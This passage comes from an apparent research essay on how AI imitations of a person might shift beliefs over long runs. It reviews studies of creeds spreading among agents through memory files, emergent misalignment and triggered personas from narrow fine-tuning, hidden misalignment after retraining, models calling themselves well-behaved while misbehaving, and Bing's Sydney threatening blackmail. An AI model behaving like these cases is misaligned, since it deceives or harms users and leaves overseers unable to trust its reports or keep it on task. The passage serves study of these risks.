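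There is good reason to doubt that an agent started Crustafarianism. Agents on the network normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how regularly accounts posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25, whereas a score above 1 suggests that a person is prompting it at odd times. The account that founded Crustafarianism scored above 1. After a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again, the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 percent. The religion might have faded anyway, and irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote the founding post. But none of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

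The movement was also tiny. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 51 subscribers to its forum on a network of 27,269 agents, or about one in 500, and subscribing requires no commitment. It is also unclear whether the subscribers shared any beliefs, since they may have been reproducing religious language from their training data.

Influence of any kind seems to have been weak on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents' posts hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that no agent stayed influential for long. Chen and colleagues found almost the opposite in their society of 104. Agents on Moltbook could choose among thousands of unrelated posts, whereas the smaller society had one topic and a group of persistent campaigners.

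*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a creed can outlast a conversation. Its agents were ordinary assistants, not simulated people, so the results bear mainly on how a change might persist. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them had instructions to spread a creed. The researchers had automatically refined these instructions over many rounds to make them spread better. They counted another agent as a convert only if it clearly advocated the creed in its own memory file. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a creed about the welfare of whales, and in one run the agents abandoned the project to plan software for translating whale calls. Haiku did not adopt a creed of AI supremacy, though Gemini 3 Flash did.

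In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, and the researchers deleted each agent's context after every meeting. A creed could survive only in files that the agent had written for itself. Some creeds survived ten meetings in a row, but their content often changed. One about the rights of AI systems lost its claims about rights and kept the custom of honoring the next agent. Another was about American dominance at first and ended up being about the importance of the hardware and operating system that the agents ran on. These creeds still spread as well as before, so counting converts would not have revealed that the last ones believed something quite different from the first.

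Where an agent saved a message also affected how often it passed the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this with messages that prescribed an action instead of a belief. Agents that had saved the message in the file that loads whenever they start passed it on 55 percent of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file did so 17 percent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. Agents with no defined identity were easier to infect. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, though a similar warning would probably do less for people. Some of the warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the message to delete its instructions.

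How long a change lasts in agents like these depends largely on what they save and reread. If the judge's imitation began each day by reading its own notes, one persuasive correspondent could affect it for years by getting a sentence into those notes, though deleting the sentence would undo the change.

### People can leave

The simulated people seem to be radicalized far too easily compared with human recruits. Nine in ten guests at the Unification Church workshops Barker studied never joined. In the simulated election, the average agent moved two thirds of the way to the extremists' position under three of the four models.

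But the two figures measure different things. People who joined the Unification Church could lose their jobs, friends and savings, while a simulated secretary who pledges thousands of dollars a month to a cause gives up no real money. A better human figure to compare with the simulated ones would be the share of guests who left the workshop thinking somewhat better of the church, which was presumably much higher than 10 percent.

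People can also leave, as most of the guests in Galanter's study did after two days. Seckin and colleagues told their recruiter never to say goodbye, and the target had to answer for all 30 turns, so their experiment measures what happens to everyone if nobody can leave. If a person had a 10 percent chance of ending such a conversation at each turn, only about 4 percent of people would reach the end (0.9 to the power of 30), and they would be the most receptive ones.

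Some of the apparent amplification may therefore come from the situation rather than the imitation. An accurate imitation of the judge would stop reading a fanatic's letters after the second one, as she would. But a court that used it to answer mail might require it to reply to every letter, which would put it under pressure that she had always been free to avoid.

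## What further training does to a learned imitation

Language models further trained as helpful assistants played most of the simulated people described so far. When such a model plays a stubborn man and gives in to an argument, it may be imitating how stubborn men give in or just behaving like an assistant. The laboratory would have the same trouble telling the two apart if it built its imitation of the judge on a commercial chatbot.

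Psychotherapy is a good place to look for the difference, because clients want lasting change and experienced counselors know how slowly it usually comes. Trainee counselors already practice on simulated clients, and several research groups have studied how realistic these simulated clients are.

### Clients who improve too fast

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in simulated clients that earlier researchers had also noticed. The clients reveal painful things early, accept any new view of their problem the therapist offers, and solve it within one session. One client, built with an older system called Patient-ψ, had explained her fear of criticism by the fourth exchange and was proposing her own solutions by mid-session.

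PatientAct uses explicit rules to make clients open up slowly. Each client has a trust score between 1 and 4, which starts at 2.5, and the therapist's behavior can raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 at a time. Each memory has a trust threshold, so a client may mention trouble getting out of bed straight away but a childhood rejection only when trust is high. If the therapist approaches a sensitive memory too soon, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back.

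The researchers ran 40 situations, half about depression and half about anxiety, through PatientAct and three older systems. All four used GPT-4o and talked to the same simulated therapist for 15 turns. People with a background in psychology then rated half of the 160 conversations without knowing which system had produced them. PatientAct scored 4.15 out of 5 for realistic behavior and 3.82 for believable resistance, while the best scores among the older systems were 3.52 and 3.15.

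All four systems used the same model, so its assistant training can't explain the differences between them. Some of the excessive cooperation must come from how a system presents the persona to the model. When Sabour and colleagues put a client's whole profile into the context at once, the resistance score fell to 2.78, below the scores of all three older systems. A model with a secret in its context tends to bring it up. An imitation of the judge that learned from ten years of her behavior, without a written summary of her life in its context, might not have this fault.

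The raters compared these clients with their own idea of a client, and nobody checked the conversations against transcripts of real ones. When the researchers removed the steps in which PatientAct chooses an emotional reaction and a behavior before replying, people rated this version lower on all five measures, but GPT-5.4 rated it higher on all five. A laboratory that used a model to judge its imitation's stubbornness could easily pick the wrong version.

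In *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025), 18 counseling professionals and students each used SimPatient to hold three ten-minute sessions with the same simulated patient, who drank too much. On average, they rated the realism of the patient's inner changes 7.9 out of 10. But several asked for more resistance, one professional mentioned "the perfection of the client", and a student said that real patients relapse much more often. The remark about relapse is the most relevant to conversion. A simulation that improves too readily and then stays improved would exaggerate both how often people change and how long the change lasts.

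Steenstra and colleagues suspect that assistant training makes simulated clients agreeable, because earlier research found that models trained on people's ratings of their answers tend to be agreeable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, agree, but add that publicly available counseling conversations rarely include difficult clients, because the people who prepare them for release tend to remove such exchanges for ethical and privacy reasons. If so, even a model trained only to predict text would learn to produce cooperative clients. None of these studies compared the same model before and after assistant training. Pohl and colleagues did so for single arguments and found no consistent effect on accuracy, so it is plausible but unproven that assistant training is responsible.

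### Training resistance in

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the fault with more training. They started from 1,849 Chinese counseling sessions and used a language model to find moments when the counselor's words would probably provoke resistance. The model then rewrote the client's next few replies, after which 1,761 of the sessions contained resistance. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these sessions, then trained it again to reason about the client's motives before replying, with rewards based on counselors' ratings. They called the result ResistClient and compared it with older systems in full sessions with a simulated counselor.

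| Simulated client | Cooperative replies | Average turns per session | Realism, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 88% | 11.2 | 1.87 |
| AnnaAgent | 79% | 12.7 | 1.95 |
| ConsistentMI, set to be unreceptive | 62% | 16.7 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | 61% | 17.9 | 2.39 |

ConsistentMI cooperated almost as rarely as ResistClient, but counselors found it less realistic. Liu and colleagues attributed this to ConsistentMI repeating the same kind of refusal.

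Another test checked whether models resisted at the same points as real clients, by giving them the counselor's side of existing sessions and having them write the client's replies. The published scores imply that the original clients resisted in about 34 percent of their replies. GPT-5.1, working only from a description of resistance, resisted in a similar 36 percent, but only 59 percent of its resistant replies came where the original client had resisted. Qwen3-8B without the extra training resisted too often, in 45 percent of replies, and only 37 percent of those matched the original client's timing. After both rounds of training, it resisted in 38 percent of replies, and 70 percent of those matched.

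So a written instruction can produce the right amount of resistance at the wrong moments, and training on examples can improve the timing. The test somewhat favors ResistClient because the test clients came from the same collection as its training sessions. Much of the resistance in that collection was also generated by a language model, although counselors checked the labels.

Correction can also make a simulated person too resistant. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, gave 94 novice counselors three simulated patients whose instructions, based on experts' advice, made them resist suggestions. Between 88 and 92 of them rated each patient as authentic. But one participant said the patient was stuck "in a loop" of polite refusal, and that most real people would call the third or fourth suggestion a good idea just to end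 the discussion.

That is one person's opinion, but the training results support it. The researchers randomly assigned the novices to practice with or without feedback on their technique. Those without feedback made fewer unsuitable suggestions afterwards, but their use of empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Louie and colleagues think the novices learned this from the patients. The patients reacted skeptically to suggestions, as instructed, but responded in much the same way whether or not the counselor showed empathy, which might have softened a real patient.

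If strangers could talk the judge's imitation into anything, the laboratory might train it to resist them. The imitation could then reject a friend's good reasons as well, which would make it too hard to persuade. Nobody has tested how trained resistance affects change over months. The longest of these experiments had three short sessions.

### The assistant behind the character

An assistant can also stop behaving like itself without being told to play a character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how, in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a second identity, Sydney, which declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. Researchers can now follow some of these changes inside a model. A model's internal activity at each step of its computation is a long list of numbers, and a consistent difference between two such lists gives a direction. *Persona vectors* identifies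 directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and uses them to predict how training will change a model's character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in models' internal activity that represents the assistant character. They had three models play 275 characters and averaged each model's activity for each character. The largest difference among these averages was between characters such as consultants, reviewers and analysts and characters such as bards, hermits and prophets. The models' ordinary assistant character was at the same end as the consultants.

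Lu and colleagues asked models to take on 50 roles close to the assistant, including a lawyer, and the models usually kept describing themselves as AI systems. They took on the roles fully more often when the researchers pushed the models' internal activity away from the assistant. Without such a push, a chatbot told to play the judge may behave like an assistant that knows some law.

The direction also affected models that had only learned to predict text. The researchers gave two such models openings like "My job is to" and pushed them towards the assistant. The models then wrote more often as therapists or consultants, and less often about a spiritual or religious purpose. Assistant training might therefore make a simulated person easier to persuade about basic income but less likely to take up a religion. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment measured how models completed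 sentences, not how a simulated person changed.

Conversations can also push a model along the same direction. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. When researchers forced the models' activity very far from the assistant, some produced mystical text, such as "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code" from a model that was supposed to be a debugger.

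A model's position along this direction depended mostly on the latest message, so the change doesn't seem to last as a conversion would, even though that sentence alone might suggest one. The content of the latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If the user went back to asking about spreadsheets, the model would probably go back to responding as the assistant.

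Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold a model in place. If *h* is the internal activity, *v* the assistant direction and *τ* a minimum, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activity lies along the direction. If the minimum is 5 and the measurement is 3, the formula adds 2 units of *v*. If the measurement is 6, it changes nothing. This cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60 percent, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The laboratory could look for a direction that represents the judge's usual character and do the same. But this would hold back any movement away from that character, including a change of heart that the judge herself would have had.

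### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a task that seems unrelated to character can change its character. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment in which Betley and others discovered this. They trained GPT-4o on programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the user had not asked for or been warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and training on the same insecure code did not seem to cause it when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

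In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training and had another model score answers to eight open-ended questions, with 100 for the best conduct. Training on insecure code lowered GPT-4o's average score from 93 to 68 and GPT-4.1's from 93 to 42, while training on secure code lowered neither.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice instead of code. The advice covered health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions on each. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. So the laboratory could cause it by accident, for example by teaching the judge's imitation a new area of law from examples full of mistakes.

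To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after retraining. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. They argue that a model learns many characters, including villains, while learning to predict human text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to leave a security hole without a warning. Making the model more like a villain therefore lowers its training loss, and the model also picks up the villain's other habits.

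This explanation fits the finding that training on insecure code seemed harmless when the code was requested, since a teacher's helper has an innocent reason to write it. But it is probably incomplete. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the training also weakens other features, and that reactivating some of these can restore good behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes further tests by Drake and Eberstadt. When training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, removing a persona direction throughout cut misaligned answers from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4 percent. But when training adjusted every parameter, steering the model away from the persona direction raised misaligned answers from about 24 to 51 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*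 (2026) still lists the cause as an open question.

### How easily the change reverses

A little further training can undo much of the effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered them to 0.5 percent. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behavior remained above its original level even after longer training.

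Later work found that a restored model could also become misaligned again. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), very few good examples were at first enough to restore a model, partly because the good and bad training examples differed in superficial ways. Once the researchers had evened out these differences, they could make the same model misaligned and then well behaved again several times.

Retraining can also hide the change. Dubiński and colleagues took models that seemed well behaved and asked them questions that resembled the harmful part of their training.

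| What the model learned from | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | 0% | Up to 8.7% on three questions shown |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
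| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The model in the first row gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The last row also qualifies the original finding that training on insecure code does no harm if the user requested the code. A laboratory could retrain the imitation of the judge and see normal answers to every standard question, yet the imitation could still behave quite differently whenever a case resembled the faulty examples.

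The form of the training material also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written documents that strongly activated the features involved. These documents did not reliably cause the broad change, but artificial questions and answers based on them did. This suggests that a laboratory would be less likely to cause the change by training only on the judge's own letters and conversations than by first having a language model turn them into thousands of questions and answers.

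### Conversion or replacement

These changes resemble a conversion in several ways. They are sudden and broad, and deleting a conversation doesn't undo them because they are in the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues' explanation also resembles James's picture of ideas moving from the edge of a mind to its centre, since the villain was already in the model before the further training.

But a person who converts still follows the same policy, whereas further training replaces the policy with a different one. The old and new versions of the judge's imitation would behave differently even if the laboratory gave them exactly the same life, so nothing in that life would explain the difference. How often this happened would depend on how often the laboratory retrained the imitation, not on how many simulated years it had lived through. People's work can change them too. A programmer who secretly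 sabotaged customers' software for a year might well grow callous, but there is no sign that writing sloppy code makes people admire Hitler.

Another experiment by Betley and others, which Dubiński and colleagues revisited, looks much more like one character replacing another. The training set contained 90 questions answered as Hitler might have answered them. Many of the answers were harmless, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Each of these questions included a request for an unusual answer format. The set also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. When a later question included the same request, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. Without the request, it behaved normally. It would be odd to call this a conversion to Nazism, since the old character was still there and returned when the format changed.

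The same mechanism might distort a simulated conversion, though nobody has tested this. Suppose the judge gives up wine and starts reading Augustine for reasons of her own. If the laboratory trains her imitation on records from those months, a few details typical of converts might lead it to act like a stereotypical convert and express beliefs she never held.

Other evidence suggests that the training partly damages a model's ability to play anyone. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, using ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings for 19 percent of its answers before the extra training and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less stable. When the researchers asked the same question ten times in the same persona, the ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona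 and question, compared with none before the training.

Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still gave high ratings to caring for others and to fairness. The original models rated both low when they played toxic characters, so the retrained models should have done the same if a villain had simply taken over. In one model, the researchers also found that the internal differences between personas had become less varied, most clearly in the last stages of its computation. This supports their view that the training blurs the distinctions between characters, whether or not it also favors a bad one.

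The secure-code result may be the most worrying for simulated people. The code was harmless and GPT-4o still behaved well as an assistant after training on it, yet the share of extreme answers rose from 19 to 48 percent. Pohl and colleagues found that simulated people usually lean towards neutral, so this training pushed in the opposite direction. Teaching the judge's imitation to use the court's new filing software might make its opinions more extreme, even if every example were correct.

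The laboratory couldn't rely on asking the imitation whether it had changed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model separately on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves that way, while others behaved badly but still identified themselves as well-behaved AI systems.

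The laboratory can keep a copy of the imitation from before each round of training and give both versions the same letters to answer. If only the new version renounces the bench, the training is the likely cause. Some of the letters would have to resemble the new training material, since a change may not show in its answers to other letters.

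## How small conversion rates add up over long runs

Even an imitation that never goes through further training may change a great deal if it runs for long enough. Suppose its chance of converting is *h* each year. Its chance of getting through one year unconverted is 1 − *h*, and its chance of getting through *n* such years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The probability that it converts at least once is therefore

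1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

At the annual rate of 0.002 used earlier for people going through an upheaval, the chance of converting at least once is 11 percent over 60 years, roughly an adult lifetime, and 86 percent over 1,000 years.

The relevant measure for an imitation is subjective time, meaning how much thinking and experience it goes through, rather than calendar time. No person lives for 1,000 years, but if the judge's imitation ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would go through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. After about four calendar months, it would be more likely than not to have converted.

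A yearly conversion rate assumes that a subjective year contains the usual mix of events. An imitation that only answers letters has no divorces or bereavements, so a rate per letter would be more useful. If one letter in a million would convert it and it answers 5,000 letters per subjective year, its yearly rate is 0.005.

### Why the rate may not stay constant

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of converting every year, which is almost certainly false. If 80 percent of people never convert and each of the other 20 percent has a 1 percent chance of converting each year, the average rate starts at 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 percent a year. But the total share who convert can never exceed 20 percent.

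| Years | Mixed population, share who have converted | Constant rate of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9% | 11% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 300 | 19% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 86% |

An imitation that learned only the average would follow the right-hand column. Its yearly rate would be correct at first, but over 1,000 years it would convert more than four times as often as the people it imitates. The laboratory would have trouble noticing the difference in its data. For 1,000 people recorded for 60 years each, the columns predict about 91 and 113 conversions, and chance alone could easily move either number by ten.

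*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows how such mixtures mislead researchers. Among people who haven't converted yet, the share who could ever convert keeps shrinking, so the group's average rate falls even though no individual's rate changes. In the example above, it falls from 0.2 percent a year to 0.12 percent after 60 years. Released prisoners likewise become less likely to reoffend as time passes, and Vaupel and Yashin point out that this can happen without any of them reforming, because the incorrigible ones may have gone back to prison first.

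The same doubt applies to the fall in religious switching after age 30. If it happens because the people likely to switch have already done so, a long run of many imitations would eventually have no likely switchers left. If it happens because people settle down as they age, an imitation of a 25-year-old that never aged might keep switching at the same rate for centuries.

A good imitation might get this partly right, because its policy takes the whole history as input. A long history without a conversion is evidence that the person belongs to the 80 percent, and training on many long lives would reward a system for lowering its rate in such cases. But the system needs access to that history. If its context covers just the past month, it can't distinguish 500 uneventful years from one, and it may keep applying the rate of 0.002. Even with the full history, it would have to extrapolate after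 the first century or so, because no record of a human life goes further.

The average is wrong for any one person. If the judge is among the 80 percent, her true chance of converting in 1,000 years is zero, while the imitation's is 86 percent. If she is among the 20 percent, her chance is nearly 100 percent, so the imitation is slightly less likely to convert than she is.

### Going back

Having converted at some point isn't the same as being a convert now. Suppose converts return to their old outlook at a rate *r* of 2 percent a year, while others keep converting at 0.2 percent. The share of converts stops growing once conversions and returns balance, which happens at

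*h* / (*h* + *r*) = 0.002 / 0.022

or about 9 percent. After 1,000 years, 86 percent of such imitations would have converted at least once, but only 9 percent would be converts at any given moment.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of *r* for people. The figure James knew, six lapsed converts in a hundred, isn't a yearly rate. The rate of return probably also falls with time. Vaupel and Yashin note that relapse rates do so among former smokers and drinkers. If so, an estimate based on a few years of follow-up would overstate how many of the remaining converts will eventually go back.

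Outlooks also differ in how hard they are to leave, and over a very long run this can matter more than how often people adopt them. In an invented example, an imitation adopts and leaves an ordinary faith at the rates above, and each year it also has a one in 10,000 chance of adopting a fanatical creed that nobody ever leaves. The chance that it has adopted the creed is 0.6 percent after 60 years, 9.5 percent after 1,000 years and 63 percent after 10,000 years. By year 1,000, it is already slightly more likely to hold the creed than the ordinary faith.

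Fanatics don't accumulate like this among people, because people die and their children start afresh. The laboratory could get a similar effect by restarting the imitation from its original state every few subjective decades, but this would erase whatever the imitation had learned since the last restart.

### Many copies at once

The laboratory could run 1,000 copies of the imitation for one year each instead of running one copy for 1,000 years. At a rate of 0.002 per year, it should expect two conversions. If the copies convert independently, the chance of at least one conversion is still 86 percent, but almost all the copies would be unchanged and could overrule the converts.

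If all 1,000 copies of the judge receive the same inputs and make the same random choices, either all of them convert or none does. The expected number of conversions is still two, but there is a 99.8 percent chance that none converts and a 0.2 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between, and even a small shared component can greatly raise the risk. Suppose three copies decide each case by majority vote. If they convert independently, the chance that at least two convert in a given year is about 12 in a million. If one conversion in ten has a cause that affects all three, such as a news event or a pamphlet sent to every copy, that chance rises to at least 200 in a million. Engineers have the same problem with backup parts. Vaupel and Yashin calculate failure rates for backups that fail independently and apply the same formula to a married couple,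 but they warn that a common cause of death can make the formula unrealistic.

Conversions among copies of one language model may share more causes than conversions among married people do. In Pohl and colleagues' study, each model favored much the same arguments whatever persona it was given. Slightly different personas might therefore do little to stop one well-written letter from persuading every copy.

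### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

So far, the calculations have left out the imitation's own errors. It learned from situations that the judge's actions led to, but its errors can push it into situations she would never have been in. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the run.

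*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation of how mistakes add up. Suppose the imitation makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *T* steps, and never recovers after its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1), and the imitation then acts wrongly from that step on, for *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all *t* gives the expected number of wrong steps, which grows roughly as *T*²ε until it approaches its ceiling of *T*.

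If an imitation made one mistake per thousand letters and always recovered at once, it would produce an average of 0.1 bad letters in a run of 100 and one in a run of 1,000. If it never recovered, the averages would be about 5 and 368, so a run ten times as long would have about 75 times as many bad letters.

The growth is much slower if the demonstrator can recover from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound of *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator would recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the total grows only in proportion to *T*. The paper's method achieves this by training the learner on situations it has reached itself, with the demonstrator's actions as the correct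 answers. One test was steering in a kart-racing video game, where a learner that has only watched good driving may have seen few examples of how to get back from the edge of the track.

The judge can recover from most mistakes. If a careless sentence in one letter suggested that she opposed all prisons, she would correct it in the next. But a conversion lasts. If the imitation slips into writing like a convert and its history comes to contain several devout letters, the judge herself would probably carry on from that history as a convert. Handing the correspondence back to a perfect imitation of her wouldn't undo the change, so *u* could be large in this case.

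*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the older analysis was too pessimistic about some learners trained with log loss, as language models are. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the error needn't grow faster than the length of the run. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible score, didn't grow in longer runs.

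However, Foster and colleagues also prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the demonstrator acts partly at random, unless a condition similar to recovery holds. Someone with a small chance of converting is such a demonstrator. Their guarantees also assume that the learner could in principle represent the demonstrator exactly, and that the demonstrations are as long as the run, but ten recorded years of the judge's life are only a hundredth of a 1,000-year run.

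None of these results predicts how an imitation will go wrong. Errors that compound over a long run could lead it to adopt a new faith, but they could also lead it to write rambling letters about filing deadlines, which a court would notice.

### How opinions change as text accumulates

Experiments on language models support the worry that a growing context changes what they do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary assistant models without a persona to choose a side on a question, had them do something that filled their context, and then asked again.

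In one task, two models debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In another, a model read political books or documents of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also tested actions, for example by having the model act as a border officer who had to use software tools to approve or deny an application with missing documents. Another model judged which side each action favored.

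| Model | Answers changed after debate | Actions changed after debate | Answers changed after reading | Actions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
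| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its answers after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7 percent after ten rounds with a partner that relied on facts and data. Actions changed too, but Geng and colleagues say they only partly matched the stated answers. After debate, Claude's actions changed much more often than its answers. In longer conversations, stated answers settled early while actions kept changing. If an imitation of the judge behaved like this, a laboratory that only asked for its opinions might conclude that it had stabilized while its rulings were still changing.

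Looking up a topic on the web changed GPT-5's answers only 1.7 percent of the time, probably because research tools collect short excerpts. Reading long texts had more effect, and the effect didn't depend much on particular passages. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 90 percent of its answers when the 200 most relevant sentences were blacked out. A long file from one side of a case might therefore influence an imitation's answers to questions that the file barely mentions.

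These percentages can't go into the formula as conversion rates. The dilemmas had no obviously correct answers, so some answers would presumably have changed if the questions had just been repeated. The researchers measured the changes immediately and didn't check how long they lasted. They also don't seem to have made a comparison with people, who might change many answers after ten rounds with a capable opponent.

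Changes in a long context don't necessarily keep growing, either. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with AI agents, mostly programming, with up to 2,484 user messages each. They paused a copy of each session at various points and asked the agent unrelated questions, such as its favorite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3.

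On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. The drop was often there at the first point tested and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Automatically shortening the context didn't reliably remove it, but one short exchange reminding the model of its role restored nearly all the models tested. So this kind of change comes quickly, levels off and is easy to reverse, unlike a lasting conversion that has a small chance of happening each year. It was also mostly a change of manner. For example, models that normally deny having preferences started naming Python as their favorite language.

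Ding and colleagues found that text from unrelated sessions lowered the scores about as much as text from the session itself. This is less reassuring for anyone relying on many copies, because copies that work on different cases might still change in similar ways.

### Where a change is kept

A running imitation can change in its context or in its parameters, also called weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current language models remember nothing from one conversation to the next. If the laboratory cleared the context every evening, a conversion would last until that evening at most. At a yearly rate of 0.002, the chance that the imitation was a convert at any moment would be at most about five in a million. But the imitation would begin each morning with no memory of the previous day's cases.

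An imitation would need some kind of memory to work for years. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed that saved notes can carry a creed from one context to the next. Notes can also change without any persuasion. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the strength of a recorded preference can drift when a system repeatedly summarizes its own memory and loses detail each time. For example, "she usually prefers short sentences for first offenders" might become "she prefers short sentences" and later "she opposes long sentences".

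Training the imitation on new experience would instead change its weights. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) warns that many small updates can add up to substantial drift. The drift can compound when a model learns from targets produced by a version of itself, because a shift in the model also shifts its later targets. The paper penalizes distance from a recent saved version, which kept drift under control in its experiments. But the saved version is regularly replaced, so the penalty doesn't cap the total drift. The judge's imitation could stay close to the previous month's version every month and still end up far from the judge after a few hundred months.

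The laboratory might hope to avoid changing the weights at all, but some researchers doubt that an imitation with fixed weights could follow a person through years of learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, led to a long exchange about this. Byrnes imagined a model that has never seen any linear algebra and is given textbooks on it in its context. He predicted that it couldn't build on the ideas, because at every step it would have to make sense of all the unfamiliar concepts again within a fixed number of layers. A student could build on them because her brain changes as she reads. He thought that the model's own notes wouldn't help, since it would understand them no better than the textbooks.

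One commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to itself and reuse them, and that the internal activity from this earlier text would work much like changed weights. Training could also reward models for writing notes that work. Another commenter found Byrnes's argument convincing. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment.

The answer probably matters less for conversion than for mathematics. A judge who becomes a nun adopts a worldview that many books describe, so a model's weights already contain most of what it needs to imitate her afterwards. If Byrnes is right, an imitation with fixed weights would mainly miss conversions to an outlook that someone works out over years and that nobody has written down, so it would be worse at imitating the founders of new religions than their followers.

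Other work suggests that some kinds of learning do need changes to the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that adapt a model through its instructions or context with methods that retrain it. Compressing the context saved computation but didn't make models much better at learning new tasks. Continued reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, adapted best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

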